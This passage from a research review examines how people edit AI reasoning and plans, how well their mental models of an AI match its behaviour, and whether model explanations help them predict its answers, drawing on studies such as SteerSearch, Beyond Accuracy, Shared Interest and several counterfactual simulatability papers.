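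In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) still list this among the features of recent ChatGPT interfaces, but they cite OpenAI's 2026 material and did not test the product, so it is uncertain whether the newest versions keep the feature in the same form.

Experiments by Thakur and colleagues show why a model may handle such interruptions badly. Suppose a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the model finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then interrupts to ask how many countries that team has played in. The model may look up the countries and still answer "the Harlem Globetrotters". It has found the right evidence but answered the old question, an error the researchers call answer-target anchoring.

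They attribute the problem to training. Search-R1, an existing method, rewards a model for answering one fixed question through search and reasoning, so the model gets little practice at changing its goal. SteerSearch also trains the model on searches that a program interrupts with a new question at varying points. The program removes any answer the model has already given but keeps its reasoning and search results. The model then earns its reward by answering the last question correctly.

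The table compares the two methods on four sets of questions that require several facts. The model receives the whole problem as one question in the second column, a series of smaller questions as interruptions in the third, and the same smaller questions all at once in the fourth.

| Correct final answers | One question | Interruptions | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 33.9% | 11.1% | 16.5% |
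| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 41.5% | 36.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3% | 44.6% | 38.7% |

SteerSearch repaired most of the damage in the smaller model without making it worse at ordinary questions. But the smaller Search-R1 model also did badly when it received all the questions at once, so interruption was not its only problem. It seems to have had trouble with any series of questions in which only the last one counted. SteerSearch also did substantially better than a version of Search-R1 that Thakur and colleagues trained on the same smaller questions without interruptions.

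An optional extra reward compares the model's reasoning after an interruption, h, with the user's requests before and after it:

Δ = similarity(h, requests including the new one) − similarity(h, earlier requests)

A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. If Δ is positive, the reasoning has moved towards the new request, and the model being trained gets a larger reward. This reward raised accuracy under interruption from 31.3% to 39.6% in the smaller model, but only from 44.6% to 45.1% in the larger one.

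Leaving old answers in place did more harm than leaving old, unfinished reasoning, especially in Qwen3-4B. This offers some support for deleting old conclusions after an edit, as Deep Interaction does. SteerSearch also helped on human-written conversations, but its advantage shrank in a 14-billion-parameter model, and commercial models may already have had similar training.

### Experts with a slider

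Some users can edit a model's activations instead of its text. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with words. The tool splits CLIP's activations into components, describes each one with words and example images, and ranks them by their apparent influence on the prediction. A slider changes a component's strength:

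new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

At m = −1 the component disappears, and at m = 1 it doubles. In one task, text in a picture misled the model about what the picture showed. In the other, the model predicted a lower-status job for a woman than for a man, and users could try suppressing a component labelled "woman".

All eight participants fixed both errors, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. The tool showed them the correct label, and both errors were easy to see in the images, so harder errors would be a better test. One participant fixed the first error in four attempts without recognising what had caused it. This participant got the desired output but had no prediction to test, so the process was more trial and error than informed steering.

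Only one participant understood how the slider worked. Most of the others thought it changed the model's weights. Three worried that changing one component would affect others, and three pointed out that fixing one image does not show that the model will do better on the next. One suggested displaying a score for the effect on the whole model, so that users could decide whether a local fix was worth it. Labarta and colleagues summarise an earlier study with 190 participants, which found that readers could detect emotions that researchers had steered into a language model's text. Steering too strongly made the text less coherent. The study did not test whether steering helped anyone complete a task.

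### Editing an agent's plan

A mistake in a plan can matter more than one in an explanation because an agent (a model that can use software tools) may act on the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight.

The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. If a step combined "check the debt" and "pay it", the agent could omit one of them, so the user needed to split the step. Users could also add, delete or rewrite steps. During execution, they could approve each action, comment on it or specify a different one. The researchers compared all four combinations of automatic and user-involved planning and execution.

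Being involved helped people fix imperfect plans and errors in execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also increased mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

The researchers had expected that editing a plan would make users better at judging it. They counted trust as calibrated when a user trusted a plan with the top quality score or distrusted one with a lower score. Involvement did not improve this, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled people. (People's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions is a wider problem for correction.)

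The choice of tasks makes it hard to say exactly when users should step in. All three high-risk tasks began with an imperfect plan, while all three low-risk tasks began with a correct plan that already had the top score and so could only stay the same or get worse. If involvement helped more with credit card payments than with alarms, this could be because people took more care with money or because there was more to fix.

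The study also doesn't distinguish between kinds of plan edit. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) is better designed for this. The same people use two planning tools, one with standard feedback and small edits, and another that adds comments on a chosen part of the plan and larger changes to its structure.

### What editing costs the user

The token savings in Deep Interaction don't account for the user's time. On the 200 hard problems, the students averaged about 3.1 rounds per problem, counting each unsolved problem as four rounds. In each round, someone had to read a solution and find a mistake in it. If that took five minutes, a problem would take about 15 minutes, and the user might prefer to solve it alone.

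Checking a plan is worthwhile when the losses it prevents outweigh the time it takes. Suppose a check takes two minutes, one plan in ten has an error, and an undetected error takes 15 minutes to fix. Even a perfect checker would save only 1.5 minutes per plan on average, so checking every plan would waste time. If the error instead sent $12,000 to the wrong account, the two-minute check would be worthwhile. In both cases, users benefit less from checking if they miss errors or make good plans worse.

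A system can demand less of the user's attention by asking for help only at certain points. An early version of Hippo paused at every node, which was too demanding, so Pang and colleagues limited the pauses to places where GPT-4o predicted that the user could help. Even then, one participant took the repeated questions as a sign that the model was not very good. A neuroscientist who later used Hippo for research on memory reached a pause where the model had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism. The neuroscientist could see why the model had paused but had nothing to add.

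## What does it mean for a model to match a human mental model?

Anyone who edits an AI's plan or chain of thought has to use their mental model of the AI to guess what the edit will do. The guess is more likely to be right if that mental model matches the AI. However, researchers use phrases like "matching a mental model" for at least three different relations, and an AI can have one without the others.

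Imagine a fruit packer who works with an AI that examines photographs of apples and rejects the bruised ones.

- Predictability means that the packer's picture of the AI correctly predicts what it does. One measure is the share of new apples for which she predicts the AI's decision.
- Similar reasoning means that the AI relies on the same features, concepts or causal links as a person doing the task. One measure is the overlap between the parts of the photograph that the AI uses and the parts that the packer uses.
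- Shared understanding means that the packer and the AI hold compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A researcher can ask both of them the same questions, such as who checks the stalks, and count the matching answers.

Suppose the AI rejects every apple photographed under a yellow lamp. Once the packer notices this, she can predict its mistakes, although no sensible person would judge apples that way. A second AI might look only at brown patches, as she does, and still surprise her by rejecting an apple for a speck she would have ignored. A third might match her understanding that rejected apples go for juice and that she checks the stalks, but detect bruises using infrared light, which she can't see.

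### Knowing when the AI is wrong

A doctor may have an AI that recommends which patients should join a costly outpatient programme. She can use it well without knowing how it works, as long as she knows when to overrule it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term error boundary for the line between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In simplified notation:

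f(x) = true if the AI is right about case x, otherwise false

m(x) = true if the person trusts the AI on case x, otherwise false

Here f is the error boundary and m is the person's mental model of it. The person accepts a wrong recommendation when m is true but f is false, and rejects a correct one when m is false but f is true.

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how people learn an error boundary. Objects move along a production line, and an AI called Marvin classifies each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a button that supplies the correct answer but earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could do well only by learning when to distrust Marvin.

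In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to overrule it on those too. The player then made a mistake on another small red circle before apparently realising that colour didn't matter.

The researchers varied how simple the boundary was. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because each error had more possible explanations. But adding conditions to a single rule raised earnings, because it made the errors more specific. A boundary that takes longer to describe is therefore not always worse for the user.

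They also varied how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, whether on all, 85% or 70% of them, the share of players who chose correctly rose over time. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, that share stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. In that case, accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so a cautious player lost little by never accepting.

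Each version had 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn the boundary.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different results for the team. Suppose Marvin is right about 90 objects out of 100. If all ten errors are on small circles, a player who knows this accepts the other 90 answers and earns $3.60. If the errors fall at random, the player's best policy is to accept everything, which earns $3.60 − $1.60 = $2.00. An AI with random errors would have to be right 98% of the time to earn the player $3.60. So it can make sense to choose a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to learn, as the researchers recommend. (An update can undo this learning if it moves the errors, even when it makes the model more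 accurate.)

Real errors seldom follow such a neat rule. Even when they do, the person may not see the feature the rule depends on. If Marvin failed on heavy objects and the screen didn't show weight, its errors would look random to the player.

People who use language models have a harder problem, because they see a few answers and have to guess how the model will do on very different questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. The guesses were consistent enough for a program to predict them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. For example, someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem may trust it with a simple sum that it gets wrong. Current models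 make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but they could have the same problem if people don't expect the mistakes that remain.

These measures concern predicting whether the AI will be right. A person can also try to predict the answer itself. Tests of counterfactual simulatability, for example, measure how well an explanation helps people predict answers to related questions. The two kinds of prediction can differ, since a player could know exactly when Marvin would fail without knowing how it classified anything.

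### Comparing what the model and the person rely on

Similar reasoning is harder to measure because neither the model's reasons nor the person's are directly visible. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, approximate the model's reasons with a saliency method, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced the output. For the person's reasons, they use the parts that people marked as relevant. If S is the set of parts that mattered to the model and G is the set that people marked, the three scores are

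IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The vertical bars mean the number of parts in a set. G ∩ S contains the parts in both sets, and G ∪ S contains the parts in at least one. IoU stands for "intersection over union".

Suppose we divide a photograph of a tractor into small squares. A person marks the 40 squares that show the tractor, the model relies on 50 squares, and 30 squares are in both sets. The IoU is 30/60 = 0.5, the ground truth coverage is 30/40 = 0.75 and the saliency coverage is 30/50 = 0.6. If the model relied on only 10 squares, all showing one tyre, its saliency coverage would be 1 because it used nothing outside the tractor. Its ground truth coverage and IoU would both be 0.25 because it ignored most of the tractor.

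Combining these scores with whether the model was right gives eight patterns. The examples come from a model that classifies photographs.

| Overlap | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Uses almost all of a trailer truck | Uses a moped but answers "motor scooter" |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Uses only a tractor's tyre | Uses the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart and answers "whippet" |
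| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Uses a streetcar and the tracks | Uses a trailer truck and the field beside it and answers "harvester" |
| Low IoU | Uses a helmet to recognise a snowmobile | Uses a church behind a moped and answers "church" |

In the moped example, the model focused on what a person would look at but still gave an answer that many people would not expect, so its reasoning was similar to a person's without being predictable. In the snowmobile example, the model's reasoning differs from a person's but can be predicted, because a user who learns that the model relies on helmets can expect that it may miss a snowmobile whose rider isn't wearing one.

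A dermatologist spent half an hour using these patterns to examine a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. At first the model seemed to do well, because it often relied on the lesion itself. But in many images it relied on the surrounding skin or on artefacts in the photograph, and the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." This was reasonable, because the artefacts occurred only in the benign images of that dataset but could just as easily appear in a photograph of a malignant lesion at a clinic. Someone checking images at random might not have noticed how often the model relied on something other than the lesion.

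The scores depend on accurate information about what both people and the model use, though. The people who marked the images usually marked the whole object, which isn't necessarily what a person uses to recognise it. A person may recognise a dog from its face alone, but may recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck only because of the ice around it. Saliency methods can also misrepresent what the model used. Different methods give different scores for the same model, so it makes sense to compare only scores from the same method.

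Even a perfect overlap would not show that the person and the model use the same part in the same way. The packer might judge a brown patch by its colour and the AI by its shape. A better test of whether they rely on the same causal link would be to change only the colour and see whether both change their decision.

*Abstraction Alignment*, later work by Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), compares how a model groups concepts with a hierarchy that people have written down, in which oaks and maples are trees, for instance. The method adds up the probabilities the model gives to the members of each group, then measures how much the model's uncertainty falls from the members to the groups. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which Yang and colleagues also used to decide when to intervene in reasoning.

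Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Its entropy is 1.37, using logarithms to base 2. If all three answers are trees, the entropy at the group level is 0, because all the probability is on trees. If the answers belong to three unrelated groups, it stays at 1.37. A person would probably forgive confusion between trees more readily than confusion between unrelated things.

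A model can share a person's concepts and still surprise them. A concept bottleneck model might recognise bone spurs just as a radiologist does, but give them a weight she doesn't expect. Its bone-spur score might also encode information about things other than bone spurs, a problem called leakage.

### Shared understanding in teams

Research on shared mental models began with human teams. According to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), the central idea is that people coordinate better when they have similar understandings of their task and of one another, because each can anticipate what the others will do and need. A field study of 71 military combat teams found that similarity in both kinds of understanding predicted performance.

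Similarity is the share of questions that team members answer the same way, and accuracy is the share they answer correctly. If the packer and the AI give the same answer to nine questions out of ten, but five of those shared answers are wrong, their similarity is 90% and neither can have an accuracy above 50%. Some researchers count only similarity as part of a shared mental model. Similarity is enough for conventions, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, where any choice works if everybody makes it, but questions about how a plane flies also require accuracy.

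It is unclear how much of this carries over to teams that include an AI. The review found no quantitative link, as of 2022, between any version of the idea and better performance in such teams. One study reported benefits from giving robots a common model of the task and team, but did not measure the human's mental model. Another found that shared understanding between people and virtual agents correlated with better performance, but it relied on people's own ratings of that understanding.

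The AI also needs some model of the person. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) calls this a user model, to distinguish it from the user's mental model of the AI. Marvin had no user model, so even a player who had learned its error boundary perfectly did not share an understanding with it. *Building Shared Mental Models between Humans and AI for Effective Collaboration* (Kaur, Williams and Lasecki, 2019) proposes, but does not test, that an AI could build a user model by predicting the person's answer to each case and having the person confirm or correct the prediction.

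One part of shared understanding in their proposal is "cognitive consensus", or agreeing on what an outcome means but not necessarily on how to reach it. For example, a person and an AI might both take "yes" to mean "not defective" but inspect entirely different features to decide. Teams need this agreement even when their members can't reason in similar ways.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The gap was clearest in decision-making tasks. Poor shared understanding could explain this, but so could people trusting the AI at the wrong times.

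### Finding out what a person thinks

All three relations require some knowledge of a person's mental model. Researchers can only infer this from what the person says or does, so they end up with their own model of it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists eleven ways to infer a mental model, including these three.

In a prediction task, the researcher shows the person new cases and asks what the AI will do. This is quick and gives a clear score, but the score depends on which cases the researcher chooses. Someone could correctly predict what the AI will do with every ordinary apple and know nothing about the yellow lamp. Asking how confident the person is and why also helps, since a correct prediction may be a guess.

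A researcher can have a person draw a diagram of how they think the parts of a system fit together, then compare it with an expert's. In one example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six claims, so a user whose diagram includes three of them would score 50%. This score measures completeness better than correctness, because the user might also have drawn several false connections. Diagrams also take time to make, and a person who draws a good one can't necessarily predict what the system will do. In one study, the quality of people's diagrams did not match how well they did on a prediction task.

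Thinking aloud means describing one's thoughts while using the system. It can reveal misunderstandings that the researcher wouldn't have thought to ask about, but it produces long transcripts that take a lot of work to analyse. People also can't report everything they know. They may control a simulated factory well with a limited or wrong understanding of it, or believe they understand a machine until someone asks them to explain it.

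Asking people about an AI can change what they believe about it. A person who hears "How trustworthy is the AI?" may become more suspicious of it, and a packer who has to explain how the AI detects bruises may start to think about lighting for the first time. This is useful for training packers, but it makes it harder to measure what they believed beforehand. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method. For predictability, prediction tasks should probably get the most weight, since they directly test whether people can predict what the AI will do.

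### Whose mental model should count?

Novices and experts often have different mental models, and which one an AI should match depends on the kind of match. Predictability matters most for the person who has to act on the AI's output. If an engineer can predict an AI's errors but the doctor using it cannot, the doctor will still accept bad recommendations, and testing only experts like the engineer would not reveal the problem.

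If the goal is for a model to reason like a person, an expert is usually a better standard than a novice, who may rely on the wrong features. But an expert in the task may not understand AI. A dermatologist knows which parts of a lesion matter but may have no idea how a model processes a photograph. Technical training doesn't guarantee an accurate mental model either, as most of the machine learning specialists who debugged CLIP misunderstood what its slider changed.

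Experts also disagree with one another. Boggust and colleagues avoid relying on one person's view by using hierarchies that a whole field shares, such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. These are practical standards, but they may not match how any particular doctor thinks.

Shared understanding has to involve the particular people on the team. A novice packer and an experienced one may need the AI to explain different things or hand over different apples. Team members don't need identical knowledge, as long as each knows what their own role requires and what to expect from the others.

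### When the person is wrong

A closer match is not always an improvement. Suppose a player wrongly believes that Marvin fails on red squares. Making Marvin fail there would match the player's mental model, but it would make the team worse. Correcting the player's belief would be better.

Reasoning similar to a human's can be undesirable for the same reason. The dermatologist who rejected the skin model was also intrigued by some images where it had correctly used the skin around a lesion. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge, and the dermatologist wondered whether the model was detecting changes that people miss. If so, training it to look only at the marked lesion would make it ignore useful information.

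The overlap scores can't show whether a model uses a real sign of cancer in the surrounding skin or an artefact, because both can produce the same scores. One test would be to hide the surrounding skin and see whether the model's diagnoses get worse, using photographs from several clinics so that the same artefacts are unlikely to help.

Human categories sometimes fit the task poorly. In the image dataset that Boggust and colleagues used, sharks belong with fish, while whales and dolphins belong with aquatic mammals. If a model gives 60% to "shark" and 20% each to "whale" and "dolphin", grouping the animals this way lowers its entropy only from 1.37 to 0.97, so it is still uncertain about the group. Yet the three animals look alike in small, blurry photographs. Putting them in one group is zoologically wrong but may be sensible for a system that only has to warn swimmers about large animals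 in the water.

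## Can people predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning?

A model's explanation can be sensible and still give people the wrong idea of what the model will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. Someone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it said the opposite.

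Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's answers to related questions after seeing an explanation of its answer to an original question. These questions are "counterfactual" because they test what the model would have answered if the original question had been different.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues measure this in two ways. They first have language models write a set of questions related to the explanation. C* is the set of those questions for which the explanation lets a reader infer an answer. For each question x′ in C*, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers and o(x′) is the answer the model gives:

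precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

The last term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so precision is the share of the reader's answers that match. Suppose a reader can infer answers to 6 of 10 related questions about food in Casablanca, and GPT-4 gives the same answer to 4 of those 6. The precision is 4/6, or 67%. The other 4 questions, which the reader could not answer, don't affect the score.

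This means an explanation can be precise but apply to only a narrow range of questions. The second measure captures how varied the questions are:

generality = 1 − E [ α(x′, x″) ]

Here α is the similarity between two questions in C*, and E is the average over all pairs. One way to compute α is to divide the number of words the two questions share by the total number of distinct words across them, leaving out minor words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share 3 of 6 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. If C* contained only these two questions, the generality would also be 0.5.

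Readers don't always agree on what they can infer from a model's explanation. In one example, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would compare turtles with sharks, and others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, using common sense to fill in missing facts.

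### The first results

The main test used yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 77.3% and 76.8%. The researchers had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more predictive, since the model can use it to produce the answer, but they found no clear difference. To check the measure, they made a model justify answers it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

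Explanations that people found more plausible were not more predictive. Annotators rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Noisy ratings can't fully explain this result, because different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Rewarding a model for explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

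These models are now old, and guessing would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who had seen only GPT-4's original answer might also have done well, and the study didn't measure how much the explanation added.

### Before and after reading the explanation

In the first phase of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

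The study had 28 volunteers and 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up. Three different language models wrote the first three kinds. The other four each made a particular change to the original question:

- Reversing an assumption, for example by supposing that France has a president and not a king.
- Replacing a key term, such as "car" with "sports car".
- Changing a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds".
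- Adding context, such as the fact that a possible pet is a large wild tiger.

| Correct predictions by people | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| Context added | 76% | 82% |
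| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, participants' predictions were about 2 percentage points more accurate overall, or roughly 15 more correct out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that raise confidence this much without much improving accuracy could be worse than no explanation for a user deciding whether to overrule the model.

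Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they included a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but could mislead when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, GPT-4's explanation in one case had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a participant reasoned that it would classify police work as dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and these improved far more than people did. The weaker model improved by about 30 points and the stronger one by about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped both models about 1 point more than chains of thought did.

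Some of the gain may have come from the judges becoming more willing to guess. They could decline to infer an answer, and before it saw explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added context, which is worse than tossing a coin. But the explanations did correct the judges' tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, explanations made the judges assume this 20 to 30 percentage points less often.

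Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other, but in Hong and Roth's study, the model judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence that people would gain as much.

### Which explanations help?

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations that models write themselves with feature attributions, a saliency method in which a program alters pieces of the input and measures which changes affect the answer most. GPT-5 mini then predicted how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. The table gives the range of improvement in its predictions across the three models.

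| Type of explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in more fluent English | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording evidently didn't help much. The influential words alone were also nearly useless, probably because a word like "1263" means little outside its sentence.

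Chains of thought did much better than explanations written afterwards, unlike in the two earlier studies. A likely reason is that the original question and the follow-up were about the same passage, and a chain of thought covers more of that passage. In one example, the model writes that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up asks when that office was founded, so a reader can tell that the model will almost certainly decline to answer.

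A further test supports this explanation. When GPT-5 mini used the Llama model's chain of thought to predict that model's answers, its accuracy rose by 24.0 points. Using the same chain to predict the other two models' answers still raised its accuracy by an average of 18.2 points. So about three-quarters of the benefit seems to have come from information about the task rather than about the Llama model's particular behaviour.

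### Predicting longer outputs

A model can summarise an article in many ways, so nobody can be expected to predict its exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split an explanation into separate points and count how many appear in the new output:

precision = points that appear in the new output / all points in the explanation

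Suppose a model explains that its summaries include the key event, the date, a quotation and the outcome. If its next summary has everything except a quotation, the precision is 3/4, or 75%.

When human annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's outputs, precision for news summaries was 81% with a chain of thought and 89% with an explanation written afterwards. For medical suggestions, it was 51% and 59%. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models may describe a skill such as summarising better than they describe decisions that depend on stored knowledge. A small detail can also completely change medical advice. For example, someone who has chest pain when exercising may get different advice if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement.

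The news result may be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers asked for explanations in general terms, and most people would expect a news summary to include the key event even without reading an explanation. As in the 2023 study, the researchers collected no predictions made without an explanation to compare against. The medical scores are also rather uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points.

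### Newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation provides:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. The largest possible increase was 27.5 points, so the normalised gain was about 35%. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

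The cases came from real datasets. For example, a model might be asked whether a patient has heart disease, and the follow-up would be a similar patient who differed in one or two details, such as age. This avoids a problem with the earlier method, whose follow-ups could depend on facts the explanation didn't mention. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, a reader can't tell whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

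As in the Wikipedia test, much of the gain did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

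Five language models made all the predictions. Without explanations, they too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer. Explanations made this error much less common. The two strongest predictors were already more accurate, so they gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A person who knows a model well may likewise gain little from its explanations.

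Some explanations were badly misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across all models, the normalised gain was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases, so a good average doesn't mean users can rely on a particular explanation.

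### Finding the step that matters

In all of these studies, someone changes the question and a person or another model predicts the new answer. But a user who edits a chain of thought changes the reasoning and leaves the question the same. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), comes closer to this situation by testing whether people can tell which earlier step affects a later one.

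Each step is one sentence. To test whether step t depends on an earlier step c, the researchers removed c, kept the other steps before t, and had the model write step t again:

t depends on c if M(q, steps before t) ≉ M(q, steps before t without c)

Here q is the question, M gives the next step the model writes, and ≉ means the two versions differ in meaning. A language model judged whether they differed, and the researchers counted only clear cases.

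Eighty people answered 50 multiple-choice questions about reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The models were solving school arithmetic problems, so their reasoning was easy to follow. Each question marked a target step and four earlier steps. Exactly one of the four would change the target step if it were removed. As a hint, participants saw how the changed target step would begin.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Those with a technical background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. Combining people's judgments by taking the most popular choice gave the right answer on only 40% of the questions. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is below chance and suggests that something about Qwen's text drew people towards the wrong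 steps.

### Was the test fair?

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right choice of earlier step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began, "So first, maybe I should find", and may then have done the same calculation in a different order. A reasonable person might choose the earlier step that gives the length of a sprint, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the question also gives the length.

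The right choice in another question was "Okay, let's see." The model had worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, and its next step was "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers removed "Okay, let's see" from the beginning, the model stated the total cost instead. Both versions could easily end with $64. The test compared only the next step, so it can't show whether any of the removals changed the final answer.

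This makes the low score less surprising, because a person looking for logical connections would have no reason to choose "Okay, let's see." But it also supports Levy and colleagues' view that models use text in ways that people don't expect.

Another limitation is that the problems were easy enough for both models to solve all of them. The questions also contained the necessary facts, so the models could often reach the answer without a particular step. In an example from Jia and Mu, someone changes "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12" in a problem about apples. The model may continue with 8 as if nothing had changed, point out the error and return to 8, or continue with 12. Their main model followed errors much more often on harder arithmetic, so people might be better at predicting the effects of edits there, as long as they can still follow the reasoning.

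Removing single sentences can also hide real dependencies. In a problem about sheep in three cities, most participants chose the step that gave Charleston four times as many sheep as Seattle. The next calculation needed this fact, but a later step repeated it, so removing the first mention had no effect, though removing both might have. The model can also rewrite a missing step, as *Thought Branches* (2025) points out. That paper recommends having the model continue many times from the same point, so that researchers can measure how many attempts it takes to remove a step's content and how much the output changes once it is gone.

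Generating the continuation repeatedly would also show the size of an effect. Levy and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next piece of text, which removes random variation but can exaggerate small changes. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of beginning its next step with "Each" and a 49% chance of beginning with "So". If removing a sentence reverses these figures, the model switches from always choosing "Each" to always choosing "So", even though each probability has moved by only 2 points. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly warns about single runs, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

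The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people can't spot small influences between sentences in easy problems, but much weaker evidence that they would miss an important mistake in a hard one.

### Predicting answers and predicting edits

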